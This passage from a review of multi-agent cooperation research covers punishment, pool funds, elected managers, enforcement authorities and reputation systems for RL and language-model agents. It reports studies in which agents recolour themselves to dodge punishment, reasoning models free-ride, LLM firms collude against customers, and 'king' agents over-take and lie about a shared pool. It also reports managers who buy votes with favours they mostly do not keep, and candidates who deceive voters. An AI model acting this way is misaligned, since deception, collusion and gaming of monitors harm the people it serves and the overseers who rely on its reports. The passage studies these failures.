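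The other game is a version of Cleanup with two types of pollution. Apples grow well only if the agents concentrate on removing one type. If they remove both equally, their work achieves nothing.

In both games, agents take on the colour of whatever they last planted or cleaned and turn grey when they eat without working. This makes free-riders easy to recognise. A zap freezes its target for 25 steps. If a second zap follows soon after, the target loses 10 points and leaves the game for 25 steps. Zapping takes time but carries no other penalty for the agent that does it.

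Across 20 runs of the berry game and 10 of the cleaning game, groups with the classifier coordinated better and earned more on average than ordinary learners. These earnings include the losses from punishment but not the extra reward for punishing, so that reward does not account for the difference.

Agents with the classifier zapped each other about as often as ordinary learners did in the berry game, and more often in the cleaning game. Ordinary learners also zap each other, for instance to compete for food. The classifier changed who was at risk. In the berry game, it increased the difference between an agent's chance of being zapped for free-riding and its chance of being zapped for planting the dominant colour. The same difference determines whether punishment deters free-riders in the public goods game.

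The researchers then varied the design in the cleaning game. When each classifier learned only from zaps that its own agent had observed, the group still earned more than ordinary learners, but less than with a public record. Setting α and β to the same value, instead of making the penalty twice the reward, reduced earnings slightly.

Freezing the classifiers partway through training mattered more. Without this, earnings rose early and then quickly fell. Vinitsky and colleagues are unsure why, but suggest two explanations. Once agents stop a forbidden behaviour, the classifiers get no new examples of it and may stop predicting that the group disapproves. Or agents may keep zapping cooperators by accident while experimenting, until the classifiers learn to predict disapproval of cooperation too. In either case, the group cannot safely keep learning its norms, so it may be slow to change them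 if conditions change.

Groups can also settle on a bad norm. Some came to plant blue berries, which no agent liked best. If the agents happen to plant blue early and zap those who don't, the classifiers learn to support blue. An agent that then plants red risks punishment, even though half the group would prefer red.

The coloured agents also make the problem easier than in most real settings. The classifier is given a single image, so it can recognise a violation only if the violation is visible in that image. Even then, agents can learn to change their appearance. In an earlier version of the berry game, agents that did nothing wrong sometimes turned grey because there was little left to replant. They learned to recolour berries rapidly to avoid looking like free-riders, and the researchers had to change the colouring rule.

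Agents lose little reward by firing in these experiments, so the results are better evidence that agents can learn whom to punish than that they will punish when it means losing reward. The designers also motivated the agents to punish by adding an extra reward to their training. If an agent's owner removed that reward, the agent could spend more time eating while others did the punishing.

### Rules that serve no purpose

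Arbitrary norms may even be useful. In 2022, Raphael Köster and colleagues trained agents to gather berries, one type of which was poisonous. The poison took effect after a delay, so agents had trouble discovering the harm on their own. They learned to avoid the poisonous berries better if other agents punished those who ate them. Adding a taboo on a harmless berry improved the results further, because it gave agents more practice at enforcing rules. Dasgupta and Musolesi report that wrongful punishment also became less frequent with such "silly rules".

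This fits the earlier difficulty with forgetting. Agents that rarely see a violation have few chances to learn how to respond, and a harmless taboo gives them more chances. However, Dasgupta and Musolesi note that berries were plentiful in this environment, so an agent's interests did not conflict with the group's. The experiment shows that arbitrary rules can help agents learn to enforce norms, but not that they help a group overcome a social dilemma.

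### Paying agents to punish

Dasgupta and Musolesi directly tested whether agents will punish others at a loss to themselves. Their populations of five agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds each. Under direct punishment, agents could punish their own partners after each round. Under third-party punishment, agents who had not played in a game could punish those who had. In some populations, agents could also choose partners using a public reputation score, which rose when they cooperated or punished a defector and fell when they defected or punished a cooperator.

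Each act of punishment cost the punisher 10 and the target 3. If the target had defected, the punisher also received a reward, for which the researchers compared two amounts:

| Reward for punishing a defector | Punisher's net result | What the populations learned |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −3 | Not to punish, and cooperation failed |
| 12 | +2 | To punish defectors, and cooperation emerged |

Cooperation failed with the lower reward even when agents could choose partners by reputation. A punisher might have recovered its loss of 3 by attracting better partners, but the agents did not learn to do this. With the higher reward, every combination of punishment and partner choice led to cooperation. The second-order free-rider problem therefore determined whether these learners cooperated, and making punishment slightly profitable was enough to remove it.

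Dasgupta and Musolesi compare the punisher's profit to that in societies where a punisher may take an offender's property. In their game, though, the offender loses 3 while the punisher receives 12, so at least 9 must come from outside. The reward could instead represent an inner satisfaction, but developers would then need to build in that disposition too. The rates are also far less favourable than in the human experiments, where spending one token removes three. Punishers in this game spend 10 to remove 3, so it is not surprising that agents without the reward did not punish.

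Among the populations with the higher reward, those with only third-party punishment cooperated slightly more than those with only direct punishment. Populations with both kinds cooperated most and learned to do so fastest. But those with only direct punishment earned the most in total, because they ended up punishing least.

The learning process explains this difference. Under direct punishment, agents initially punished cooperators as well as defectors, and defection remained high for about 350 episodes. This gave agents enough practice to learn that punishing defectors was rewarding and punishing cooperators was not. They almost stopped punishing cooperators, and cooperation then rose rapidly. Under third-party punishment, cooperation rose much earlier, so agents had fewer defectors to practise on. They never fully learned to leave cooperators alone, and these mistakes continued to harm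 the population.

The profit from direct punishment disappeared along with the defectors, so agents punished less often. In populations without partner choice, free-riding then returned in small waves, followed by renewed punishment. Punishing for profit may be unable to eliminate free-riding completely, because it depends on having defectors to punish.

### Language models with the power to punish

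Language models are trained on a lot of text about punishment, so they might be able to use it without being trained on the game. Teo tested this by having six versions of Qwen 2.5, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, play the same game as people. Groups of four played ten rounds, and each player could spend 1 token to remove 3 from another member. The table shows average contributions in the final round.

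| Players | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 9.8 | 9.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 13.0 | 10.8 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 11.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 15.6 | 13.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 12.5 | 10.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 8.0 | 7.5 |

Punishment raised human contributions by about twelve tokens but slightly lowered every model's contributions. The models contributed more than people to begin with, so their contributions had less room to rise, but that cannot explain why they fell.

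One reason may be that the models punished the wrong players. In the versions with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, players who gave more tended to receive more punishment. The 3-billion version showed almost no such relationship, and the largest model punished low contributors more. But the largest model's contributions did not rise either, so punishing the wrong players cannot be the whole explanation.

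Teo's wider results suggest another explanation. When he told the 32-billion-parameter model what the others would give on average, it adjusted its own contribution about as strongly as people do. But over ten rounds of actual play, models of all sizes kept their contributions steady or raised them slightly, whereas people's contributions fell. He concludes that the models choose a level of cooperation that fits the type of game and do not revise it much as they play. If so, fines would do little to deter them.

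The models' antisocial punishment did not seem to be revenge. The punishment a model received in one round hardly correlated with the punishment it gave in the next. In the 1.5- and 14-billion versions, the bias against generous players was already present in the first round, before anyone had been fined. In the 7-billion version, the first-round pattern was the reverse. Teo also tried calling the sanction a "deduction", a "fee" or "points", but found no consistent effect from these more neutral words.

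He warns that the pattern of targeting varied between model sizes and wordings, and that other researchers need to replicate it. Models gave their punishment decisions as text, and the software recorded zero whenever it couldn't read a number, so recorded punishment is a lower bound. If the game also treated these answers as zeros, players faced fewer fines than the models had chosen, which would weaken the test of deterrence. The study is a working draft on one family of models from 2024, so it doesn't show how more capable models would respond to fines.

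Gupta and colleagues tested newer models but did not test how punishment affects them. In their simulation, ten agents fish from a lake without knowing exactly how effort translates into earnings. Each round, every agent decides how hard to fish, may pay to punish another agent, and votes on a community rule. An agent starves if its earnings fall below zero, and the run ends when an agent starves or the fish run out.

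The researchers first ran the simulation with simple programs instead of language models. When they switched off punishment after 15 rounds, the programs depleted the lake faster, which supports the claim that sanctions can deter overfishing. However, the researchers list the cost of punishing as zero, so these programs did not face the second-order free-rider problem.

In a lake where fish grew back slowly, altruistic programs lasted longer than selfish ones. Gupta and colleagues describe the altruists as more willing to punish, but the same parameter list gives them at most a 10% chance of punishing a violation, compared with 40% to 50% for the selfish programs. If those values are correct, the altruists survived longer because they fished less, not because they enforced the rule.

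In the experiments with language models, the researchers always left punishment available. In a lake with fast regrowth, DeepSeek-R1 groups often lasted nearly to the 50-round limit, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o groups tended to last about 30 rounds. For three of the models, the researchers then removed the vote, the information about how peers were doing, or both. Groups lasted an average of 16.2 rounds with neither, 17.6 with only the information about peers, and 27.1 with only the vote.

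A rule that agents vote on might help because they use it to decide what to punish, or simply because they follow it. The experiment did not include a version with the vote but no punishment, which would have distinguished these explanations. It therefore shows that language-model agents benefit from agreeing on a standard, but not that they need to punish each other to uphold it.

Agents may also be willing to help enforce rules without imposing fines themselves. In a 2026 Google DeepMind study with 100 agents, some reported rule-breaking without being prompted. An agent may give up less by reporting a rule-breaker than by fining one, which could make second-order free-riding less tempting. But a report deters rule-breakers only if somebody with the power to sanction them acts on it.

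## The view that sanctions need a shared authority

Peer punishment depends on volunteers, who pay for each fine themselves and may fine the wrong player. A group can instead pay a shared body to impose sanctions, as a village does when it hires a warden to patrol its fishery. Such a body has money before anyone breaks a rule, so a free-rider cannot rely on its neighbours' reluctance to pay for punishment. It can make each fine just large enough to deter, whereas volunteers acting separately may together spend too little or too much. Its main advantage over peer punishment is that it can also fine members who do not help fund it.

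### Paying for sanctions in advance

Researchers call this arrangement pool punishment. Sigmund's *Emergence of the Social Contract* traces it to experiments that the psychologist Toshio Yamagishi published in 1986. Players pay into a punishment fund before the public goods game begins, and free-riders then pay a fine.

Suppose each of the four players in the worked example pays the fund 1 token out of its earnings. The table shows what one player earns if the other three pay this fee and give all their tokens to the group.

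| What the player does | Payoff before any fine | Fine needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| Pays the fee and gives 20 | 31 | – |
| Gives 20 but skips the fee | 32 | More than 1 |
| Pays the fee but keeps 20 | 43 | More than 12 |
| Skips the fee and keeps 20 | 44 | More than 13 |

The player in the second row is a second-order free-rider, and a very small fine is enough to deter it. It can also be identified before play starts, because the fund's list of payers is complete by then.

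But members pay for the fund even when nobody breaks the rules. In this example it costs the group 4 tokens a round, while peer punishment costs nothing as long as everyone gives. When one player kept its tokens and the others spent 5 to punish it, the group lost 32 tokens in total. The fund is worth its cost only if it prevents more than one such round in every eight.

Sigmund and three colleagues compared peer punishment with a shared punishment fund in a 2010 mathematical model. When the fund fined only those who kept their tokens, peer punishers did better than players who paid into the fund. When it also fined those who had not paid the fee, peer punishers did worse. Groups in the model gave up some of their earnings in exchange for more stable cooperation.

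### Why it matters that players can stay out

It is harder to explain how such a fund could begin. If one player pays the fee and contributes 20 tokens in a group with three free-riders, that player ends with 7 tokens and the free-riders have 28 each. The fund would have to take more than 21 tokens from each free-rider to leave them worse off than the contributor. If players copy whoever earns most, they will copy the free-riders.

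In Sigmund's account, pool punishment emerges only if players can opt out of the game. Each player can then stay out, join but keep its tokens, join and give tokens without paying for sanctions, or join and do both.

Suppose a player who stays out earns a guaranteed 22 tokens. When most players free-ride, those who join earn only about 20, so more players stay out. The few groups that still form are small, and some contain only givers by chance. Each member of such a group earns 32 tokens, or 31 after the fee, regardless of the group's size, so other players copy them and join.

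If the givers have no fund, free-riders soon spread among them and the cycle starts again. But each new cycle gives fee-payers another chance to become common, and once they are, the fund can fine both kinds of free-rider. This doesn't require players to plan ahead, because they only copy what works.

The argument holds only if members have an alternative that is better than staying in a group of free-riders. Households that depend on a single canal may not have one, and no country can avoid sharing the climate with the others.

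### Moving to the group with sanctions

In an experiment published in 2006, the economists Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach had people choose in every round between a group whose members could punish and reward each other and a group whose members could not. Many people at first preferred the group without these sanctions. By the final rounds, 92.9% were choosing the group with them, and free-riding there had almost disappeared.

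So people may accept a rule that allows others to fine them, even if they dislike it at first. But the members imposed the fines themselves, so the experiment does not show that they needed somebody else to do it for them.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the design with language models. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. Members of the sanctioning group received another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend on sanctions. Each token spent either took three tokens from another member or gave that member one. The agents could not talk, and their labels changed every round so that nobody could build a reputation.

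If all seven agents joined the same group, an agent gained 15.4 tokens by keeping everything. The other six could deter it by spending only 6 of their 120 sanctioning tokens. The table compares ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

| Model | Chose the sanctioning group | Average contribution | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
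| *Ordinary* | | | |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.9% | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5% | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0% |
| *Reasoning* | | | |
| o3-mini, high effort | 70.5% | 12.6 | 29.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 100% | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 42.9% | 9.3 | 7.2% |
| o1-preview | 47.6% | 9.2 | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 28.0% | 5.4 | 69.3% |

People in the 2006 experiment contributed 18.3 tokens on average, and Llama was the only model to match them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more likely to free-ride. For example, one o1-mini agent wrote that nobody could enforce cooperation in the sanction-free group, so it would earn the most by contributing nothing.

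The results for o3-mini complicate this conclusion, because its average contribution rose with reasoning effort. Something other than the amount of reasoning may therefore explain the difference between the two kinds of model. However, the high-effort figure for o3-mini and the figure for o1-preview each come from a single run. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer reasoning models may behave differently.

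It is also doubtful that sanctions produced the high contributions, because agents may join an institution without using it as its designers intended. GPT-4o almost always joined the sanctioning group, but its agents used rewards and practically no punishment. Every model rewarded more often than it punished, while people punished 1.66 times for every reward. At medium effort, o3-mini chose the sanctioning group every time but did not contribute much more than half its tokens.

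### Ostrom's principles

Many real groups have run their own sanctioning systems for generations. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation systems that their users managed themselves. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified eight principles that the lasting ones tended to share:

1. It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules for taking and contributing fit local conditions.
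3. Most people who live under the rules can help to change them.
4. Monitors watch the resource and its users, and either answer to the users or are users themselves.
5. Sanctions are graduated, so they start small and grow with repeated or serious offences.
6. Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Outside governments recognise the group's right to organise.
8. Large systems consist of smaller ones, each with its own rules.

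The shared authority in these principles does not have to be a body above the group. Users can elect a guard or take turns on patrol, in which case the authority is a set of rules about who does what.

Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner tested part of this idea in the laboratory. Their 1992 article, "Covenants with and without a Sword", takes its title from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who wrote that covenants without the sword are only words. Participants drew on a common-pool resource, and the researchers varied whether participants could talk to each other and whether they could pay to fine each other.

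Talk alone raised earnings considerably, so Hobbes was at least partly wrong. Fines without talk reduced overuse, but their cost used up much of the benefit. Groups did best when they could talk and then chose their own sanctioning system. They earned close to the maximum and rarely broke their agreements, so they had little need for fines. Here too the members imposed the sanctions themselves, but under a rule they had chosen together.

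### Turning the principles into rules for programs

*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) treats Ostrom's principles as changes to a game's structure and payoffs. Graduated sanctions, one of these principles, change the payoffs by raising the fine with each offence. Suppose a player in the worked example gains 12 tokens each time it free-rides, and is fined 4 tokens for the first offence, 8 for the second, 12 for the third and so on. A calculating player would free-ride twice, make a net profit of 12 tokens and then stop. If its record were later cleared, it could do the same again.

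The group accepts this loss because small first fines do little harm to members who make mistakes, whereas the harsh retaliation in the repeated game could end cooperation for good after a single mistake.

Jeremy Pitt and colleagues at Imperial College London wrote several of the principles in formal logic, so that software agents could run an institution themselves. A program can work out from a record of events who is a member, who currently has the power to impose a sanction and what each agent must do. The agents can also vote to change some rules while the system is running.

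In 2023, members of this group simulated a case in which exclusion was the only possible sanction. In *Incentivising Participation With Exclusionary Sanctions*, Blackledge, Papaoikonomou and colleagues placed 90 agents at the bottom of a 60-level pit with an enemy on each level. Agents could attack, defend or hide. Hiding restored an agent's health but left the fighting to others. After each victory, the agents shared out a limited supply of weapons, shields and potions.

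The agents elected a chair, who could put proposed rules to a vote. A rule might require every agent with enough health and strength to attack. The chair could deny supplies to agents that broke it, but an agent without a sword or shield was less use in the next battle, so each sanction also weakened the group. The researchers compared three ways to set its length:

- Fixed exclusion lasted the same number of levels for every offence.
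- Dynamic exclusion became one level longer for unusually healthy offenders and one level shorter for unusually weak ones.
- Graduated exclusion became one level longer with each repeat offence, up to a maximum.

Fixed exclusion worked best when it lasted four levels. With no exclusion, hiding agents used up supplies that fighters needed, and when exclusion lasted seven levels or more, too many agents went unarmed. Graduated exclusion reached its best result at a maximum of about five levels and did not get worse as the maximum rose. An agent had to serve exclusions of one, two, three and four levels before it faced one of five, and it could collect equipment between exclusions.

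Blackledge and colleagues conclude that graduated sanctions are best, but all three methods did equally well at the best penalty length. Graduated sanctions protect against choosing too long a penalty, which is useful when a group has only one chance to set the length. Dynamic exclusion gave more protection against starting with too short a penalty.

Long fixed exclusions also did less damage when a new chair cancelled the previous chair's sanctions, because frequent changes of leadership shortened the penalties to a more useful length. The researchers programmed the agents' strategies, so the results show how exclusion affects a group's strength but are weaker evidence about whether agents would learn to obey.

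### Authorities over language models

Language-model agents can respond to an authority without such programming. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested an authority in a simulated market where two firms each decided how much of two goods to produce. The firms could collude by dividing the market, so that each specialised in one good and faced little competition. This would be cooperation at their customers' expense, and the authority's task was to stop it.

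The researchers wrote the authority's rules as a public "governance graph". A firm begins as active and can move to a warning, a fine and finally suspension. It can return to active status after a set time or by earning credits. One program checks quantities, prices and market shares for signs of collusion. Another carries out the sanctions. It may make only the moves the graph lists, and it records each one in a permanent log.

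Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues state the condition for deterrence as

p × S ≥ Δπ,

where p is the probability that collusion leads to a sanction, S is the expected loss from that sanction and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding for a round. As with any fine, a less certain sanction has to be larger. If the evidence takes several rounds to build up, the sanction must also outweigh the profits from all of those rounds.

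The experiment covered 90 markets under each of three conditions, with firms run by GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On a scale from 0 for no collusion to 4 for severe collusion, the average score fell from 3.1 without an authority to 1.8 with one. The share of markets with severe collusion fell from 50% to 5.6%. Just adding a ban on collusion to the firms' instructions did not reliably reduce collusion.

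This is good evidence that an authority can achieve what a written prohibition cannot. But the firms under the authority also received a notice every round with their current status, the possible penalties and advice on how to recover, so some of the effect may have come from these reminders. A condition with notices but no fines would show how much. The scale also measures only how far the firms divided the market, so it would not detect collusion in which both firms kept prices high by producing less of each good.

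*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) puts one of the players in charge as manager. Five agents played a public goods game for 20 rounds, with the usual 20 tokens and multiplier of 1.6. The manager saw what each agent gave, while the workers saw only the total. Each round, the manager could spend up to 10 tokens of its own earnings on fines and 10 on rewards, and each token spent changed a worker's payoff by three.

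A worker gained 13.6 tokens by keeping everything, and the manager had to spend 5 tokens on fining that worker to make this unprofitable. The manager had enough tokens to deter only two of its four workers, so it had to rely on the other two cooperating anyway or fearing that they would be fined next.

Cooperation rose most strikingly in Grok 3, from 16% without a manager to 100% with one. Qwen Plus went from 0% to between 56% and 76%. However, Seyedin and colleagues counted any contribution above zero as cooperation. The groups with managers could also talk, but the comparison groups could not. In a separate test without a manager, talking raised Grok's rate to 95% and Qwen's to 62%, so the managers may have added very little.

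The mixed groups provide a fairer comparison because they could talk whether or not they had a manager. Each group contained five of six model families. With an elected manager, at least 99% of decisions were cooperative in every mix. Without one, the rate was 9 to 19.5 percentage points lower in the mixes with Qwen, but only half a point lower in the mix without it. A manager therefore seems to help most when some members persistently free-ride.

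### An enforcer can exploit its power

An authority that can fine free-riders can usually fine everyone else too. In the worked example, players earn 20 tokens each without an authority and 31 with one that works as intended. An abusive authority could take almost 11 more tokens from each player before they would be better off without it. If players can earn 22 tokens by staying out of the game, it can take almost 9 more before they leave.

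Borah's experiments with a shared pool of money show how language models use unchecked power. In one version, a king chose last and could take everything that remained. In another, a boss also chose last but had the same limit as the others. In a further version, the king announced the size of the pool before the others chose, and could lie about it. The table gives the average results for all eleven models.

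| Power of the dominant agent | Fall in survival rate compared with equals |
|---|---|
| Boss: chooses last | 34.5% |
| King: chooses last and may take everything | 72.7% |
| King who also announces the size of the pool | 87.3% |

Most of the damage came from the right to take without limit, and false information made it worse. The more of the remaining pool the dominant agent took, the sooner the pool ran out (a correlation of −0.86). Borah borrowed the design from an experiment in which people played the king, and the smaller models took three to four times as much as those people did. GPT-4o came closest to human behaviour.

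Poor understanding does not explain the collapses. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount every time, but its pools lasted only one round under a king. Another model, o4-mini, identified every false announcement in a test, yet its pools lasted an average of 1.2 rounds under a king who could lie. The other players could not stop the king, even when they could tell it was lying.

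Borah's kings do not enforce anything, though, because they have a right to take from the pool but no power to fine. Their subjects cannot talk, vote or leave. The experiment illustrates the danger of power without limits, and defenders of shared authority can reply that they are proposing a different kind of authority.

The managers that Seyedin and colleagues studied are closer to real enforcers, since they had a limited budget and faced an election every five rounds. When managers were unpaid, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen privately offered favours in exchange for votes. When managers were paid 5 tokens a round, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Grok did so too, and only GPT-4o did not. Agents kept only 18% of the deals that the researchers could trace.

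Trading votes is a sign of competition for power, but it does not necessarily mean that the manager exploits the group. Groups with a Claude manager were among the highest earners despite many such deals.

### Holding an enforcer to account

Elections are one way to limit a bad leader's power. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) added them to a version of GovSim, the simulated fishery. Eight agents fished for up to six cycles, and the stock multiplied by a random factor between 1 and 3 after each cycle. Four of the agents were candidates with different attitudes, from altruistic to competitive. Each candidate proposed a policy, and the other four voted. The winner could not fine anyone, but it alone saw how much each agent had caught, and it reported on the harvest to the rest.

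Groups with elections survived 128.6% longer than groups without a leader and caught 55.4% more in total. Part of this difference may come from the candidates themselves, because the leaderless groups had no agents instructed to be altruistic or considerate. Groups with elections also survived 35% longer than groups with a permanent leader and caught 17% more.

That average combines good permanent leaders with bad ones. When Faulkner and colleagues used GPT-4o and told the agents to be honest, groups lasted 5.8 cycles under a permanent leader who cared about the group, about 4.5 with elections, and 1.1 under a permanent competitive leader. Voters usually preferred candidates who put the group first, and competitive candidates often received no votes.

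Elections protected voters less when candidates could lie. In GPT-4o groups where three of the four candidates were mainly self-interested, groups survived 3.9 cycles when candidates were honest and 1.8 when the instructions allowed deception. Groups without a leader survived 1.9 cycles.

An election also limits a leader only if voters are prepared to replace it. In the experiments by Seyedin and colleagues, groups whose members all used the same model kept their first elected manager through all 27 elections. Mixed groups replaced theirs in 4 of 48 elections. The votes against the manager were often split between several challengers, so the manager could win without a majority. Requiring a majority might have produced more changes. But cooperation in the mixed groups was already close to 100%, so voters may have had little reason to replace the manager.

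Another safeguard is to make sanctions public. Claude, GPT-4o and Grok never broke a promise about what they would contribute when everyone could see whom the manager punished and why, but they broke between 2.0% and 4.3% of their promises when punishment was anonymous. Qwen broke about 21% in both cases. These figures measure the honesty of all players, so they do not show whether publicity makes managers fairer. The differences are also small, and the researchers ran only five trials of each setup without reporting how much the results varied.

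The governance graph limits the enforcer more directly, because a program that can impose only the listed sanctions, and records each one, cannot demand favours. This moves the problem to whoever writes the graph and decides what counts as evidence. Ostrom's answer was to let the people who live under the rules help write them, but this also gives a say to members who expect to break them.

Members can also limit an enforcer by leaving, as the players in Sigmund's model can. But leaving also lets free-riders escape a fair enforcer. The o1-mini agents joined the group without sanctions, where no one could fine them, in 72% of their choices. If they had wanted a share of the other group's contributions, its members could have made them accept its rules first.

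## The view that reputation and choice of partner do the work

Members who can leave a bad enforcer can also leave a free-rider. If agents know how a possible partner has treated others, they can help only those who have helped others. Free-riders then lose future partners, and nobody has to pay to fine them. An agent that refuses to help a free-rider also keeps what it would have given, so it has no reason to leave the refusing to others. Each agent decides for itself whom to avoid, so the group needs no authority to exclude free-riders.

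The argument is strongest where agents can choose whom they help. It is weaker for a shared canal, because the water flows past every field, including those of households that did not help maintain the canal. A bad reputation hurts those households only if they need their neighbours for something else, such as a loan.

### Helping those who have helped others

Researchers call this mechanism indirect reciprocity. One agent helps another, and a third agent later helps the first. The standard model is the donation game, in which a donor can give up an amount c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. Agents meet at random, so a recipient rarely has the chance to help the donor in return.

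*Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) showed that natural selection can favour helping those who have helped others, even if the same two individuals never meet again. In the model, an agent's image score rises by one point when it helps and falls by one when it refuses. Donors help only recipients whose score is high enough.

Whether this deters free-riders depends on how often donors know the recipient's record. Suppose helping costs 1 and is worth 3 to the recipient, everyone is donor and recipient equally often, and donors help unless they know that the recipient is a free-rider. For each time it plays both roles, an agent that always helps receives 3 and pays 1, so it earns 2. A free-rider pays nothing, but only donors who don't know its record will help it. If a donor knows the record with probability q, the free-rider earns 3 × (1 − q) on average.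 Helping is therefore better if

2 > 3 × (1 − q),

which means that donors must know the record more than one third of the time. The general condition is q > c/b. If donors know half of all records, the free-rider earns 1.5 and would do better to help. If they know only a fifth, it earns 2.4 and will carry on. The calculation ignores the free-rider's first few rounds, before it has a record.

In 2000, the biologists Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski published an experiment with Swiss students. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes eight groups of ten students, who played under pseudonyms. A donor could give up 2 francs so that the receiver got 4. The students knew that the receiver could never repay them, but they could see what the receiver had done as a donor. They gave more often to people who had given to others.

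### When a justified refusal looks like free-riding

Under image scoring, if B has refused to help others and A therefore refuses to help B, A's score falls, even though the system depends on donors refusing agents like B. The next donor may then refuse A and lose a point as well. According to *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, later theorists found that image scoring cannot keep cooperation stable once agents sometimes fail to help by mistake.

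Under image scoring, refusing to help a free-rider lowers the donor's own score, so agents have a reason to leave the refusing to others. A self-interested donor can protect its score by helping everyone, including free-riders, but this makes free-riding advantageous again.

The economist Robert Sugden had already described a better rule in 1986. Under his standing rule, an agent loses its good reputation only by refusing to help another agent that has one. Under stern judging, a stricter rule, an agent also loses its good reputation by helping a free-rider. The table shows the reputation a donor gets under each rule.

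| What the donor does | Image scoring (good or bad only) | Standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses a good recipient | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helps a bad recipient | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refuses a bad recipient | Bad | Good | Good |

In 2004, Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa compared all the rules that judge a donor by its action, its own reputation and the recipient's reputation. These three factors combine in eight ways, and a rule can label the donor good or bad in each, so there are 256 possible rules. A donor can respond to the two reputations in 16 ways, which gives 4,096 pairs of a rule and a way of responding. Only eight pairs kept cooperation high and stable despite occasional mistakes, and researchers now call these the "leading eight".

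The eight rules agree on five of the situations. Whatever the donor's current reputation, helping a good recipient makes it good and refusing one makes it bad. A good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good. The rules differ only in the other three situations, each of which can be judged good or bad, giving 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possibilities. Standing and stern judging are two of the eight. These rules need more information than image scoring, because an observer must know the recipient's reputation as well as what the donor did.

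Letting donors choose their recipients is another solution. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* (Roberts, 2015) presents a model in which donors could give to anyone in their group or to nobody. Image scoring produced cycles of cooperation and defection when pairs were random, but cooperation was close to its maximum when donors could choose. A donor who can choose doesn't have to harm its own score to avoid a free-rider, because it can help somebody else.

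### Learners must agree on what a label means

A stable rule is useful to learning agents only if they can learn to follow it. In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021) gave ten Q-learners a central judge that used the stern judging rule to label every agent 0 or 1. The agents met at random in prisoner's dilemmas, 200 times in each of 10,000 episodes.

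When the benefit of cooperation was five times its cost, the agents did little better than under a useless rule that always gave the label 0. A model in which agents copy successful neighbours had predicted about 70% cooperation at that ratio. Even when the benefit was ten times the cost, cooperation reached only about 40%.

The agents failed because a good label benefits an agent only if others respond to it. While everyone ignores the labels, an agent that cooperates to earn a good one gets nothing in return, so universal defection remains an equilibrium. The labels also had no built-in meaning. Agents could cooperate with those labelled 1 or those labelled 0, as long as they all chose the same label.

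Anastassacos and colleagues tried two remedies. One added agents with a fixed strategy of cooperating only with partners labelled 1. When these agents made up 20% of the population, the rest reliably learned to do the same. The other added an "introspective" reward, based partly on how well an agent's strategy would do against itself. This raised cooperation to at most 75%, because some agents learned to favour label 1 and others label 0. When the two remedies were combined, fixed agents needed to make up only 5% of the population to produce at least 90% cooperation.

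The task was much harder without a central judge, when a randomly chosen agent labelled the players in each encounter and received no reward for accuracy. Even when half the population was fixed, the learners cooperated only 30% of the time. Adding the introspective reward raised this to 80%, and the agents usually settled on the good-or-bad version of image scoring. However, with so many fixed agents, this doesn't show that image scoring would survive on its own.

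Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, had more success with neural networks. Pairs of agents with 4 coins each played public goods games in which the multiplier varied and they saw only a noisy estimate of it. Stern judging increased cooperation even without fixed agents. But some of the training games were not dilemmas. With a multiplier of 3.5, for example, if one agent gives its coins, the other earns 14 by giving too and 11 by keeping its own. These games may have taught the agents to cooperate before they faced a real dilemma.

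More recent work, such as *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), builds reputation into the learning process. *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (2026) also does this, linking reputation to how much agents experiment. *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) returns to the case where agents must judge each other. Methods that change how an agent learns need its developer to cooperate, so they rely partly on dispositions.

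### People and programs in Cleanup

Researchers at Google DeepMind compared learning agents directly with people. Kevin McKee and colleagues presented the model in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021). *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the comparison in detail.

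In the experiment, 120 people played Cleanup in groups of five. In one condition, each player had a different colour, and everyone could see how much each player had recently cleaned. In the other, a player's companions all looked the same and their contributions were hidden. The learning agents played under equivalent conditions. Their reward from apples was reduced by

α × max(average cleaning − own cleaning, 0) + β × max(own cleaning − average cleaning, 0),

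with α between 2.4 and 3.0 and β between 0.16 and 0.20. Cleaning one unit less than the group's average therefore cost an agent about fifteen times as much as cleaning one unit more.

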